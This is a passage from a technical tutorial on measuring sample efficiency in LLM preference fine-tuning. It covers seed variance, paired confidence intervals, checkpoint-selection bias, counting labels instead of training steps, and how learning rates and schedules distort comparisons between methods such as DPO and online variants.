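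The variation measured in preference fine-tuning is often less of a concern. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), benchmark scores for DPO and a variant had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds, and the variant scored 3.9 to 4.6 points higher than DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training sequences with three seeds and found that adding DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. DPO's effect on later reinforcement learning depended on the model and the measure.

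*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports win rates for individual runs of SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, and GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is fragile under small changes to the model's parameters. Across three seeds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had a standard deviation of 1.4 points for SimPO and 0.7 for GAPO.

Much larger differences also occur. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. They used supervised rather than preference fine-tuning. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had previously tried to interpret.

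Part of any measured spread comes from evaluation. With $N$ prompts, the variance between the runs' observed scores estimates $\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{rest}}^2/N$, not the run variance alone. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tested how much this matters when classifying problems by difficulty from a model's answers. Models trained with different seeds produced noticeably different classifications, but scoring one checkpoint twice, with new sampled answers, reproduced 81% of that disagreement with 32 answers per problem and 74% with 128. Before attributing a spread to training, researchers should therefore score at least one checkpoint more than once and subtract the variance between its scores.

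The spread also depends on what the seed changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's seeds changed the order of the data and the initial values of the added parameters, but not the training examples. An offline preference experiment that reuses one set of labels has the same limitation. Varying the seed measures how training varies on those labels, but sample efficiency is about labels in general, and another set of 5,000 might be more or less informative. Researchers can include that variation by drawing a different subset of labels for each run. Online methods include some of it automatically, because a new seed leads the model to write different responses, which then receive different labels.

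### Intervals from a few runs

With $R$ independent runs whose scores have standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% interval for the method's average score is

$$\bar W \pm t_{R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

The multiplier $t_{R-1}$ replaces 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The intervals below are for an observed standard deviation of 3 points.

| Runs | Multiplier | 95% interval |
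|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ± 27.0 points |
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 7.5 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 3.7 points |
| 9 | 2.31 | ± 2.3 points |

If a plot of three runs showed the standard error, its bars would be 1.7 points long, less than a quarter of the length of the 95% interval. Three runs is a common number. Singhal and colleagues used three seeds for their two smaller models and one for their 8-billion-parameter model, which they included to check whether the results held at a larger scale. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) is unusual in repeating the whole process with nine seeds.

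An interval computed from only two runs can be misleading. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two models trained with SimPO both scored 57.2%, so the formula would give an interval of zero width, even though the models differed by two points on questions involving four events. Two models trained with KTO, which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, scored 47.8% and 50.3%, giving an interval that extends about 16 points each way. On the four-event questions, they scored 35.0% and 41.5%.

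The formula also assumes that runs vary in a roughly bell-shaped pattern. Two of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs were almost identical and the third was far worse, which they think looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, attribute some very large standard deviations in online DPO to collapses in individual runs. When runs can fail this way, an average with a symmetric error bar hides the failures, so a plot should show each run as its own line or dot.

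Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many runs they would need to detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes at the 5% level, with a 90% chance of success:

$$R \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 4.4$, they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Both were more than they could run. These estimates assume that the two sets of runs are independent, and pairing runs across the recipes can considerably reduce the number needed.

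### Paired comparisons and overlapping bars

Suppose method A's checkpoint has a win rate of 64% on 1,024 prompts and method B's has 60%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 95% intervals run from about 61% to 67% and from 57% to 63%. Because the intervals overlap, a reader might conclude that the difference could easily be chance.

But both models answered the same prompts, and each response faced the same baseline response. Where the baseline wrote something poor, both probably won. The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

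$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. If $\rho$ is zero, the standard error is 2.1 points and the interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 8.2 points. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the standard error is 1.5 and the interval runs from 1.0 to 7.0. Researchers can get the same result without calculating $\rho$: subtract B's score from A's on each prompt, then calculate the standard error of those differences. This costs nothing extra, but it requires the verdict on every prompt, which a published plot rarely provides.

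Even without pairing, checking whether error bars overlap is a poor test of whether two estimates differ. If the estimates are independent and have the same standard error, their difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 2.8 times that standard error, but their 95% bars overlap until it exceeds 3.9 times. Bars that show one standard error separate at 2.0 times, before the difference is significant.

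Small test sets are inadequate even with pairing. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time could take about 970 questions, even when sampling adds no noise. The same formula gives about 3,900 questions if each model writes one response per prompt and sampling adds as much noise as in Miller's other examples.

The same reasoning applies to training runs. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares two designs for models that control robots, each trained with the same five seeds. Their average success rates were 79.0% and 77.9%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points, so the error bars largely overlap. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.9 to 3.1 points. But both designs did badly with seed 2 and well with seed 4, and the first design led with every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Pairing the runs by seed removes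 this shared noise, which was most of the total, and narrows the interval, also to 0.5 to 1.7 points.

The preference fine-tuning runs in *Learning Where It Matters* allow the same calculation.

| Seed | SimPO | GAPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.44% | 33.89% | 3.45 |
| 2 | 30.88% | 34.34% | 3.46 |
| 3 | 33.01% | 35.30% | 2.29 |

The differences average 3.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.67. With three seeds, the 95% interval is $3.07 \pm 4.30 \times 0.67/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.4 to 4.7 points. An unpaired interval would run from about 0.2 to 5.9. The evidence that GAPO does better in this setting is fairly good. However, all six models answered the same 805 prompts, so the interval does not account for how the difference might vary with another test set.

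Other paired experiments show a similar pattern. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), where DPO trained a model to describe its own internal states, the gain in one quality score averaged 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods, using the same three seeds for both. On the smaller model, the new method's gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The paper separates this variation between seeds from uncertainty about the choice of test problems.

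Pairing by seed helps only if the shared seed gives both runs something in common, such as the same order of training pairs or the same subset of labels. If two programs use the same seed number differently, the runs are effectively unrelated. Pairing them is still valid, but it has no benefit and leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

With very few seeds, the conclusion also depends on assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. A sign test avoids that assumption by calculating how likely one method would be to win with every seed if both methods were equally likely to win each time. The two-sided probability is 25% with three seeds, 6.25% with five and 3.1% with six. Three wins out of three are therefore weak evidence unless the differences are also similar in size.

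### Why a long lead is one piece of evidence

If one method leads at all 20 points of a win-rate curve, this is weaker evidence than 20 independent wins would be, because neighbouring checkpoints come from the same run and have nearly the same parameters. If a lucky seed puts method A ahead at step 500, it will probably still be ahead at step 600. Every checkpoint also answers the same prompts, so a test set that happens to suit A raises its whole curve.

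A smooth win-rate curve can still be inaccurate. Wang notes that jumps between checkpoints reveal prediction noise but not data noise, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. In principle, two smooth, clearly separated curves could switch order on a new set of questions.

Wang examined two training curves from a coding test with 500 tasks, where one model led throughout. Wang estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of tasks from the existing ones and recalculates the result. The curves often switched order when each model had its own draw. When both models had the same draw, the lead was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5, because it removed much of the prediction noise, which was about six times as large as the data noise. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints can therefore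 make the comparison between two runs more precise, but it can't show whether the lead would appear again in a new pair of runs.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes between noise due to the seed, the order of the data, and variation from one checkpoint to the next. Because repeated training takes a lot of compute, the paper proposes estimating noise from the variation among a run's last few checkpoints. This is reasonable for small fluctuations, but it would miss a run that went wrong early and then settled at a low score.

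To compare whole curves, researchers can reduce each run to one number before doing any statistics. A natural choice is the area under the curve divided by its length, which is the average win rate over the first $L$ labels:

$$A_r = \frac{1}{L}\int_0^L W_r(n)\,dn.$$

They then subtract one method's area from the other's for each seed and apply the paired interval to the $R$ differences. This uses every checkpoint but counts each pair of runs only once. Researchers should choose $L$ before seeing the curves, because a longer range shifts the advantage from methods that improve quickly at the start to those that reach a higher win rate by the end.

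### Choosing the best checkpoint and looking repeatedly

Researchers often report the highest point on a curve. If they choose and score it on the same prompts, the reported score is biased upwards, because chance has usually raised the highest point. In the example with 1,024 prompts, the remainder contributes an error of 1.25 points to each checkpoint. If ten checkpoints are equally good and these errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will score 1.9 points too high on average. The bias is 1.5 points with five checkpoints and 2.3 with twenty, so evaluating one method at more checkpoints than another gives it an advantage.

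The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of prompts and score it on another, or to decide in advance which checkpoint to report. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained with three seeds and scored every final checkpoint, without using test results to choose among seeds or checkpoints.

Developing a method on one seed can create a similar bias. In *Learning Where It Matters*, GAPO's win rate was 35.7% with the seed used during development, higher than with any of the three new seeds, which averaged 34.5%. One seed is too little evidence to prove that development caused the difference, but reporting that seed's result separately kept it out of the average.

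Repeated testing raises the false positive rate even when researchers don't pick the highest score. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If researchers check the result after every batch of prompts and stop as soon as the interval excludes 50%, they will declare a difference too often. The same happens if they keep adding seeds until one method is significantly ahead.

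*CELEUS* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results. It uses e-processes, which work like a bet against a proposed value of the score. The bettor starts with one unit of money. If the proposed value is correct, the bettor's expected wealth never exceeds one unit, whenever the betting stops, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. At any moment, the interval contains every value against which the bettor has not yet reached 20 units. In experiments, this method needed 54% to 62% fewer scored examples than competing methods to reach a given precision, partly because it chose informative examples to score first.

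CELEUS applies to one fixed model as the number of scored examples grows. A training curve needs another approach because each checkpoint is a different model. A simple option is to divide the permitted error among the checkpoints. With ten checkpoints, each gets a 99.5% interval, which extends 2.81 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value is then at most 5%, even though neighbouring checkpoints are related.

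### From win-rate error to label error

Sample efficiency depends on the number of labels needed to reach a target, so researchers must convert an error in win rate into an error in labels. For small errors, they divide by the slope of the curve:

$$\delta n \approx \frac{\delta W}{dW/dn}.$$

If the win rate rises by 2 points per 1,000 labels, a 3-point error in the win rate corresponds to an error of 1,500 labels. When the slope falls to half a point per 1,000 labels, the same 3-point error corresponds to 6,000 labels.

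The ratio between two methods depends on the relative error, which varies in a less simple way. Suppose a win-rate curve starts at 50% and approaches 70%, following $W(n) = 50 + 20\,(1 - e^{-n/10{,}000})$. The table shows the effect of a 1-point error.

| Target | Labels needed | Slope per 1,000 labels | Error in labels | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2,900 | 1.5 points | 670 | 23% |
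| 60% | 6,900 | 1.0 point | 1,000 | 14% |
| 65% | 13,900 | 0.5 points | 2,000 | 14% |
| 68% | 23,000 | 0.2 points | 5,000 | 22% |

Ratios are imprecise at low targets because the number of labels is small, and at high targets because the curve is nearly flat. A target in the middle of the curve gives the most reliable comparison.

When researchers test often, noise also makes the win rate appear to reach the target too early. Suppose the win rate rises by 2 points per 1,000 labels, researchers test every 250 labels, and each test has an independent error of 1.5 points. On average, the first checkpoint to measure at or above the target will come about 380 labels before the true win rate gets there. Fitting a smooth curve to the checkpoints and using the point where it reaches the target removes most of this bias.

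With several seeds, researchers can avoid the conversion and measure the label ratio directly. Suppose method A reaches 60% after 4,000, 6,000 and 5,000 labels with three seeds, and method B after 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The ratios are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.50. Averaging their logarithms, which treats halving and doubling symmetrically, and converting back gives a ratio of 0.55, with a paired 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.83. Method A probably needs fewer labels, but the reduction could be anywhere from 17% to 64%. If a run never reaches 60%, it has no ratio, and leaving it out would make the method that failed look better than it is. Researchers then need to report how many runs reached the target, or choose a lower target that all of them reach.

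## Why a training step is not a unit of data

To compare methods by the labels they need, researchers must know how many labels each method had used at every checkpoint. Many win-rate curves plot win rate against training steps instead. Depending on the method and its settings, one step may use hundreds of new labels, a handful or none.

### Counting labels, responses and computing

Suppose a method has already used $L_0$ labels when its first step begins. It trains on batches of $B$ examples and uses $q$ new labels per example. By step $t$, the number of distinct labels it has used is

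$$L(t) = L_0 + t \times B \times q.$$

A label counts once, however many times training returns to it. Similar formulas give the number of responses generated and the amount of computing:

$$G(t) = G_0 + t\,B\,g, \qquad C(t) = C_0 + t\,B\,\big(g\,c_{\mathrm{write}} + s\,c_{\mathrm{score}} + c_{\mathrm{update}}\big).$$

For each example, the model writes $g$ responses and a reward model scores $s$ of them. The three values of $c$ are the average compute used to write one response, score one response and include one example in the update. These averages rise during training if the model's responses grow longer. $G_0$ and $C_0$ cover work done before step 0, such as training a reward model.

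Here $N$ is the size of a preference dataset collected before training.

| Method | $L_0$ | $q$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, first epoch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Offline DPO, later epochs | $N$ | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | $N$ | 0 | 1 or more |
| Online DPO | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Online method that labels only some prompts | 0 | between 0 and 1 | 2 or more |

Developers usually collect all the labels for offline DPO in advance, but a checkpoint halfway through the first epoch has learned from only half of them. The table therefore counts a label when training first uses it. With 20,000 pairs and batches of 50, an epoch takes 400 steps. The model has used 10,000 labels by step 200 and all 20,000 by step 400, so the count is still 20,000 at step 1,200.

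Those later epochs can raise the win rate without any new labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 2025 paper on why two-stage training works, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise text. The model's win rate against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4o, was 26.2% before DPO, 49.7% after one epoch and 52.2% after two.

A first-epoch curve can overstate how many labels DPO needs. If the model first reaches a 60% win rate after 15,000 labels, three passes over 8,000 labels might have achieved the same. Finding out requires training separate models on datasets of different sizes.

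When developers train a reward model first, they collect all the human labels before step 0 of reinforcement learning. The win rate may then rise for thousands of steps while the label count $L(t)$ stays at $N$, so a plot of win rate against labels would show the whole run as a vertical line.

Some experiments use a learned preference model in the same way but call the training online. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a large "golden" model stand in for human raters and label a fixed dataset. Their offline method trained directly on those labels. Their online method used them to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled new responses in batches of 32 for 4,000 steps. This produced 128,000 labels from the smaller model but no new ones from the golden model, so $q$ is 0 if only human labels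 count and 1 if every judgement counts.

Online DPO with a fixed outside labeller is simpler because every step uses a full batch of new labels. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, it used 128 labels per round.

Their own method, AERO, labels only some prompts, so $q$ changes from one round to the next and the formula needs a sum:

$$L(t) = L_0 + B \sum_{i=1}^{t} q_i.$$

AERO sends every prompt to the outside labeller for the first eight rounds, which takes 1,024 labels. After that, it sends only the prompts on which its 20 learned reward models disagree most about the best response. This selected between 24 and 85 of the 128 prompts in a batch, before a filter removed pairs that were too close to rank. One round could therefore use more than three times as many labels as another in the same run. AERO also generates 20 responses per prompt, compared with two for online DPO, so it saves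 labels partly by generating more text.

The word "iteration" is also confusing because it may mean one parameter update or a whole round of collecting data and training on it. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three methods 20,000 prompts per iteration, but an iteration took 109 updates with one method and 311 with another.

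### How the ranking can reverse

In this invented example, two online methods start with no labels and both reach a 60% win rate.

| | Method A | Method B | Ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels per step | 64 | 256 | 0.25 |
| Steps to reach 60% | 800 | 400 | 2 |
| Labels to reach 60% | 51,200 | 102,400 | 0.5 |

Method B reaches a 60% win rate in half as many steps as Method A but uses twice as many labels to get there. B's curve crosses 60% at step 400, when A is still below 60% but has used only 25,600 labels. B would have to reach 60% by step 200 to match A's label efficiency.

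When $L_0$ is zero for both methods and $q$ is constant, a simple rule converts one ratio into the other:

$$\frac{n_A(w)}{n_B(w)} = \frac{t_A(w)}{t_B(w)} \times \frac{B_A\,q_A}{B_B\,q_B},$$

where $t_A(w)$ and $t_B(w)$ are the steps at which the methods first reach win rate $w$. In the example, $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. No such rule exists for a method that collects its labels before step 0. If a third method trained a reward model on 30,000 labels, it would need 30,000 labels to reach 60% whether that took 100 steps or 10,000.

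A and B could even be the same algorithm with different batch sizes. Each update uses a gradient averaged over the batch, and averaging four times as many independent examples halves the noise. Less noisy updates can speed up progress per step, especially with a suitable learning rate, but beyond some batch size the gain no longer makes up for the extra labels.

The number of steps still matters because each update has to wait for the one before it, while the examples in a batch can be processed in parallel. If an example takes the same amount of computation with either method, B uses twice as much as A to reach 60%. But with four times as many processors, B's steps could take about as long as A's, and B would finish in half the time. If labels are cheap and processors are plentiful, B may be the better choice.

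### What labels can fix and steps cannot

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) analysed the two variables separately for offline data. They assume that the sets of prompts and responses are finite, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features. The language model comes from a class with $d_P$ adjustable weights, where the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of features plus a constant for the prompt. They also assume that the reward class and the language model class both contain the correct answer.

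Their results limit how far a trained model falls short of the best possible value of the KL-penalised goal. After $n$ labels and $t$ iterations, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\text{reward model, then RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t} + \frac{e^{-t}}{\beta},$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \frac{1}{\beta}\left(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\right)^{t}.$$

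These formulas leave out constants, logarithms and coverage factors. The coverage factors make the bounds worse when the labelled pairs contain little information about some features. In the two-stage method, $t$ counts the iterations of each stage. Each iteration of DPO or reward-model training uses the whole dataset, so $t$ counts full passes and $L(t)$ equals $n$ from the first pass onward.

The terms that contain $t$ shrink exponentially as training continues. The rest depends only on the number of labels, because training moves the model towards the best fit to those labels, which differs from the truth. Suppose one response would beat another in 60% of comparisons but won only five of the ten that people judged. Further training can fit the observed 50% more exactly, but only new labels can move that figure towards 60%. Nika and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds for exact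 optimisation, so the label error does reach this size in some problems.

The following table evaluates the DPO formula with $\beta = 1$, $d_P = 1{,}000$ and all omitted factors set to one.

| Iterations | Bound with 10,000 labels | Bound with 40,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.235 | 0.632 |
| 50,000 | 0.107 | 0.312 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 200,000 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| 400,000 | 0.100 | 0.025 |

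With 10,000 labels, the bound stops improving at 0.100. With 40,000 labels, it eventually falls to a quarter of that, but it stays above the 10,000-label bound until after 100,000 iterations because the guaranteed rate of convergence slows as the dataset grows. Real training may converge much faster than the guarantee, so these numbers only illustrate how a comparison at a fixed number of iterations can favour the smaller dataset.

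Neither DPO nor the two-stage method has the better bound in every case. If $\beta$ is fixed and both have the same number of features $d$, DPO's label error eventually falls faster, as $d/n$ rather than $\sqrt{d/n}$. Nika and colleagues argue that language models usually have fewer labels than features, which favours the two-stage method. But rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so bounds of this size may be too loose in that case to be informative. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the pull towards the starting model but increases DPO's label error. With the value of $\beta$ that best balances the two, DPO's error also falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the two-stage method has a further error that more labels or training steps cannot remove.

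In online training, more steps can reduce the label error because they bring new data. A theorem by Nan and colleagues shows how the total amount of data can matter more than the number of rounds. It concerns INPO, an online method that treats preference learning as a game between two models. They construct a problem in which INPO, using batches of size $n$ for $T$ rounds, stays a fixed distance from the solution with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

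$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)}.$$

Doubling the batch size and halving the number of rounds leaves the left side almost unchanged. INPO learns only from responses its models tend to generate, and these may not include the informative ones. With $\delta = 0.1$, it can remain stuck until $n(T+1)$ exceeds about 6,700 if $\beta = 0.02$, or about 1.8 billion if $\beta = 0.01$. This is a worst case, but it shows that even many steps and labels may help little if the comparisons are uninformative.

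### Why a reward model may save labels

Training a reward model before the language model seems wasteful. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from, and scoring new responses with it adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that two-stage training and DPO reach the same solutions if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards and optimisation is perfect in both methods.

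In practice, two-stage training did better. The paper compared offline DPO with an online version that started from the same model and used the same human labels, loss and number of gradient steps. In the online version, the model generated 25 summaries of each text, a reward model trained on the human labels ranked them, and the model was then trained with DPO on the best and worst. Averaged over three seeds, the win rate was 56.1% for the online version and 49.7% for offline DPO, or 60.8% and 54.9% with a model twice as large. The two versions had the same $L(t)$ and $t$, but different $G(t)$ and $C(t)$.

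The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. A reward model can therefore learn a good, simple rule from relatively few labels. Reinforcement learning then searches only among language models that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all the language models it can represent and so needs more labels to rule out the bad ones.

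If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The paper tested this in two ways. On ordinary summaries, a round of online training raised the win rate of a model already trained with DPO from 49.7% to 59.3%. On two-word summaries, the win rate rose from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second test, the labels depended on how closely a summary matched the wording of a hidden reference, so judging accurately required knowing the reference. Online training brought no improvement in that test.

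This evidence fits the explanation but is indirect. Two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides how hard they are to write. The experiments also compared performance using a fixed set of labels and did not measure how many labels each method needed to reach the same win rate.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified case, that DPO and reward-model training differ in how many labels they need. The difference appears when the language model writes token by token, but not when the reward and the language model are both built from the same features of whole responses. A reward model only has to learn the reward, but DPO must also learn how each token affects the value of what is likely to follow, which depends on what the starting model tends to write. DPO's target can therefore depend on many features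 even when the reward depends on only a few.

In their two-token example, the reward for the opening token depends on $k$ of $d$ features. The squared error in the estimated reward differences is of order

$$\frac{k \log d}{n}\ \text{ for a reward model}, \qquad \text{and at least } \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many labels if the constants were equal. However, the estimator that achieves the better rate is restricted to a small set of features and is generally impractical to compute exactly. A practical alternative has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and in that range it is smaller than the practical estimator's guarantee, so the proof doesn't show that the practical estimator has an advantage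 over DPO.

Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large on subsets of 1,000 to 9,000 labels, with three seeds. As the number of labels fell, a separately trained reward model learned the preferences better than a DPO model used as a reward model. This experiment varies the amount of data, as a test of sample efficiency should, but it measures how well the models judge responses rather than how well they write them.

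### When equal steps are a fair comparison

Suppose two offline methods each make one pass through the same 20,000 preference pairs, in the same order and in batches of 50. Each step uses 50 new labels with either method, so the ratio of steps the methods need to reach a given win rate equals the ratio of labels they need. If they also use similar compute per example, the ratio of compute is about the same. Comparing the methods by step then shows which one reaches a higher win rate with the same labels and number of updates.

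A gap between two win-rate curves at the same training step shows a difference between the methods only if researchers have tuned each one, because a badly chosen learning rate can slow down either. Both methods must also use the same batch size, the same number of new labels per step, no repeated data and similar amounts of compute per step.

When one of these conditions fails, the comparison may still be useful for a narrower question. If both methods make three passes over the same dataset, it shows which does better with a fixed set of labels and number of updates, but not which would need fewer labels to reach a target. If one method does much more work per step, as in the summarisation experiment, the comparison shows what the extra work adds when labels are fixed. If the methods use different numbers of new labels per step, comparing them at the same step equalises only the number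 of updates.

Even then, the step axis can sometimes show which method uses fewer labels. If method A has used no more labels than method B at every step, and reaches the target win rate in no more steps, it cannot have needed more labels. Singhal and colleagues plot win rate against rounds as well as labels, and AERO, which labels fewer prompts per round than online DPO, remains competitive or ahead for much of training. Wherever AERO reaches a win rate in no more rounds than online DPO, it has also used fewer outside labels. But when the method that uses more labels per step is ahead, readers need the batch size, the number of new labels per example and the number of labels used before step 0 to tell which method is more sample-efficient.

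## How learning rates, schedules and stopping points distort equal-step comparisons

Two methods can train on the same labels in the same order and still differ in how far each update moves the model, which the learning rate controls. Most training recipes change the learning rate over time, on a schedule that depends on when the researchers plan to stop. A win-rate curve reflects these choices as well as the method, so two settings of a single method can produce curves as far apart as those of two different methods.

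### Why larger updates give an early lead

In this simplified example, training moves one number towards its best value, starting at a distance of 1. On average, each step closes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It also adds a random error, because each batch is only a small sample of the data. If the noise in one batch has variance $s^2$, the average squared distance after $t$ steps is

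$$E_t = (1-\eta)^{2t} + \frac{\eta\,s^2}{2-\eta}\Big(1-(1-\eta)^{2t}\Big).$$

The table uses $s^2 = 10$. Lower values are better.

| Step | $\eta = 0.02$ | $\eta = 0.005$ | $\eta = 0.02$, then 0.005 after step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.220 | 0.616 | 0.220 |
| 100 | 0.117 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 200 | 0.101 | 0.156 | 0.101 |
| 300 | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| 400 | 0.101 | 0.043 | 0.035 |

The run with the larger learning rate is far ahead at step 50, although both runs have used the same amount of data. Without noise, 50 steps at a rate of 0.02 would move the number about as far as 200 steps at 0.005. But larger steps also add more of each batch's noise, so the faster run's error stops falling at about 0.10, and the slower run overtakes it at about step 255. Lowering the rate after step 200 combines fast early progress with low final noise.

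If every step uses new labels, a developer who stops at step 50 gets a better model from those labels by using the larger learning rate. But the advantage comes from the rate, and a competing method might gain as much from the same change. The early lead also does not show that the method can get more from the labels by the end of training.

Real training shows a similar pattern. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), models trained with PPO on reasoning problems reached higher accuracy sooner at a higher learning rate but fluctuated more.

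A weaker penalty for leaving the starting model can also raise the win-rate curve early in training. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the penalty has no effect on the first update, because the KL divergence is at its minimum there. As the model moves away, a weaker penalty restrains it less, so the reward can rise faster without any extra information from the labels. The win rate often rises with it, until the model begins to exploit the reward model's errors.

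In DPO, the penalty strength $\beta$ has a second effect. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ has size

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which equals $\beta/2$ before the first update. With plain gradient descent, a tenfold cut in $\beta$ therefore makes the first update ten times smaller. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several values of $\beta$ and five seeds. With very small values, the model barely left its starting point. With $\beta = 0.002$ it reached a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 for $\beta = 0.01$, but the run with the weaker penalty took the lead only after the third epoch. AdamW, a widely used optimiser that rescales updates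 according to recent gradients, partly hides this effect unless $\beta$ is very small. Two DPO curves with different values of $\beta$ can therefore differ in speed as well as in how far the penalty lets the model move.

### How much tuning can change a DPO result

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on preference data with 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They rated the results on the Elo scale, which converts pairwise wins into points. The best combination was about 295 points above the worst, equivalent to winning about 85% of direct comparisons. DPO's improvement over the starting model was only 176 points, or about 73% of comparisons. The worst settings left the model below its starting point.

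These differences are much larger than the few percentage points that often separate competing methods, so a new method can appear to beat DPO only because its developers tuned it and gave DPO a poor setting. Copying a setting from another paper is risky, because Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or preference datasets. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ worked best in chat evaluations, while one five times as high worked best in a group of tests covering skills such as mathematics and science.

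ORPO, another preference method, has the same problem as DPO. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found that ORPO was extremely sensitive to the learning rate on mathematics problems. The rate ORPO's developers recommended was much higher than the best rate the paper found.

### Checkpoints taken before the learning rate has fallen

A common schedule raises the learning rate during a short warm-up, then lowers it along a cosine curve until it is close to zero at the last planned step. Models tend to perform best once the rate has fallen all the way (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023, *No Train No Gain*). A checkpoint from the middle of the run therefore understates what the method could have achieved in the same number of steps with a shorter schedule.

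Most of the controlled evidence for this comes from optimiser research on tasks such as pretraining and image recognition, not from preference data. The same mechanism should operate whenever researchers lower the learning rate during preference fine-tuning, but the size of the effect may differ.

Kaddour and colleagues describe how a comparison can be unfair. A baseline and a new method train for the same number of steps and end up equally good, but the new method's steps are quicker. When the new method finishes, the baseline is still partway through its schedule and looks worse, so researchers who compare the two at that point report a speed-up. If they had shortened the baseline's schedule to end at that point, the two might have tied.

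To avoid this, Kaddour and colleagues gave each method a separate schedule for budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. They tested six supposedly more efficient ways of training BERT and T5, two older language models. They found that none beat the ordinary baseline on later tasks after 24 hours, though some gains appeared with less time. Layer stacking, which trains a shallow model and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, scored 38.9 on a test of following instructions after 6 hours, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours, it scored 38.9 against 39.5.

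The same mismatch can affect a plot of win rate against labels. Suppose method A uses 64 new labels per step, method B uses 128, and both follow a 1,000-step cosine schedule. At 64,000 labels, A has finished its schedule, but B is only at step 500 and its learning rate is still half its peak. A fair comparison at 64,000 labels would need another run of B with a 500-step schedule. Kaddour and colleagues say that the schedule must use the same unit as the budget.

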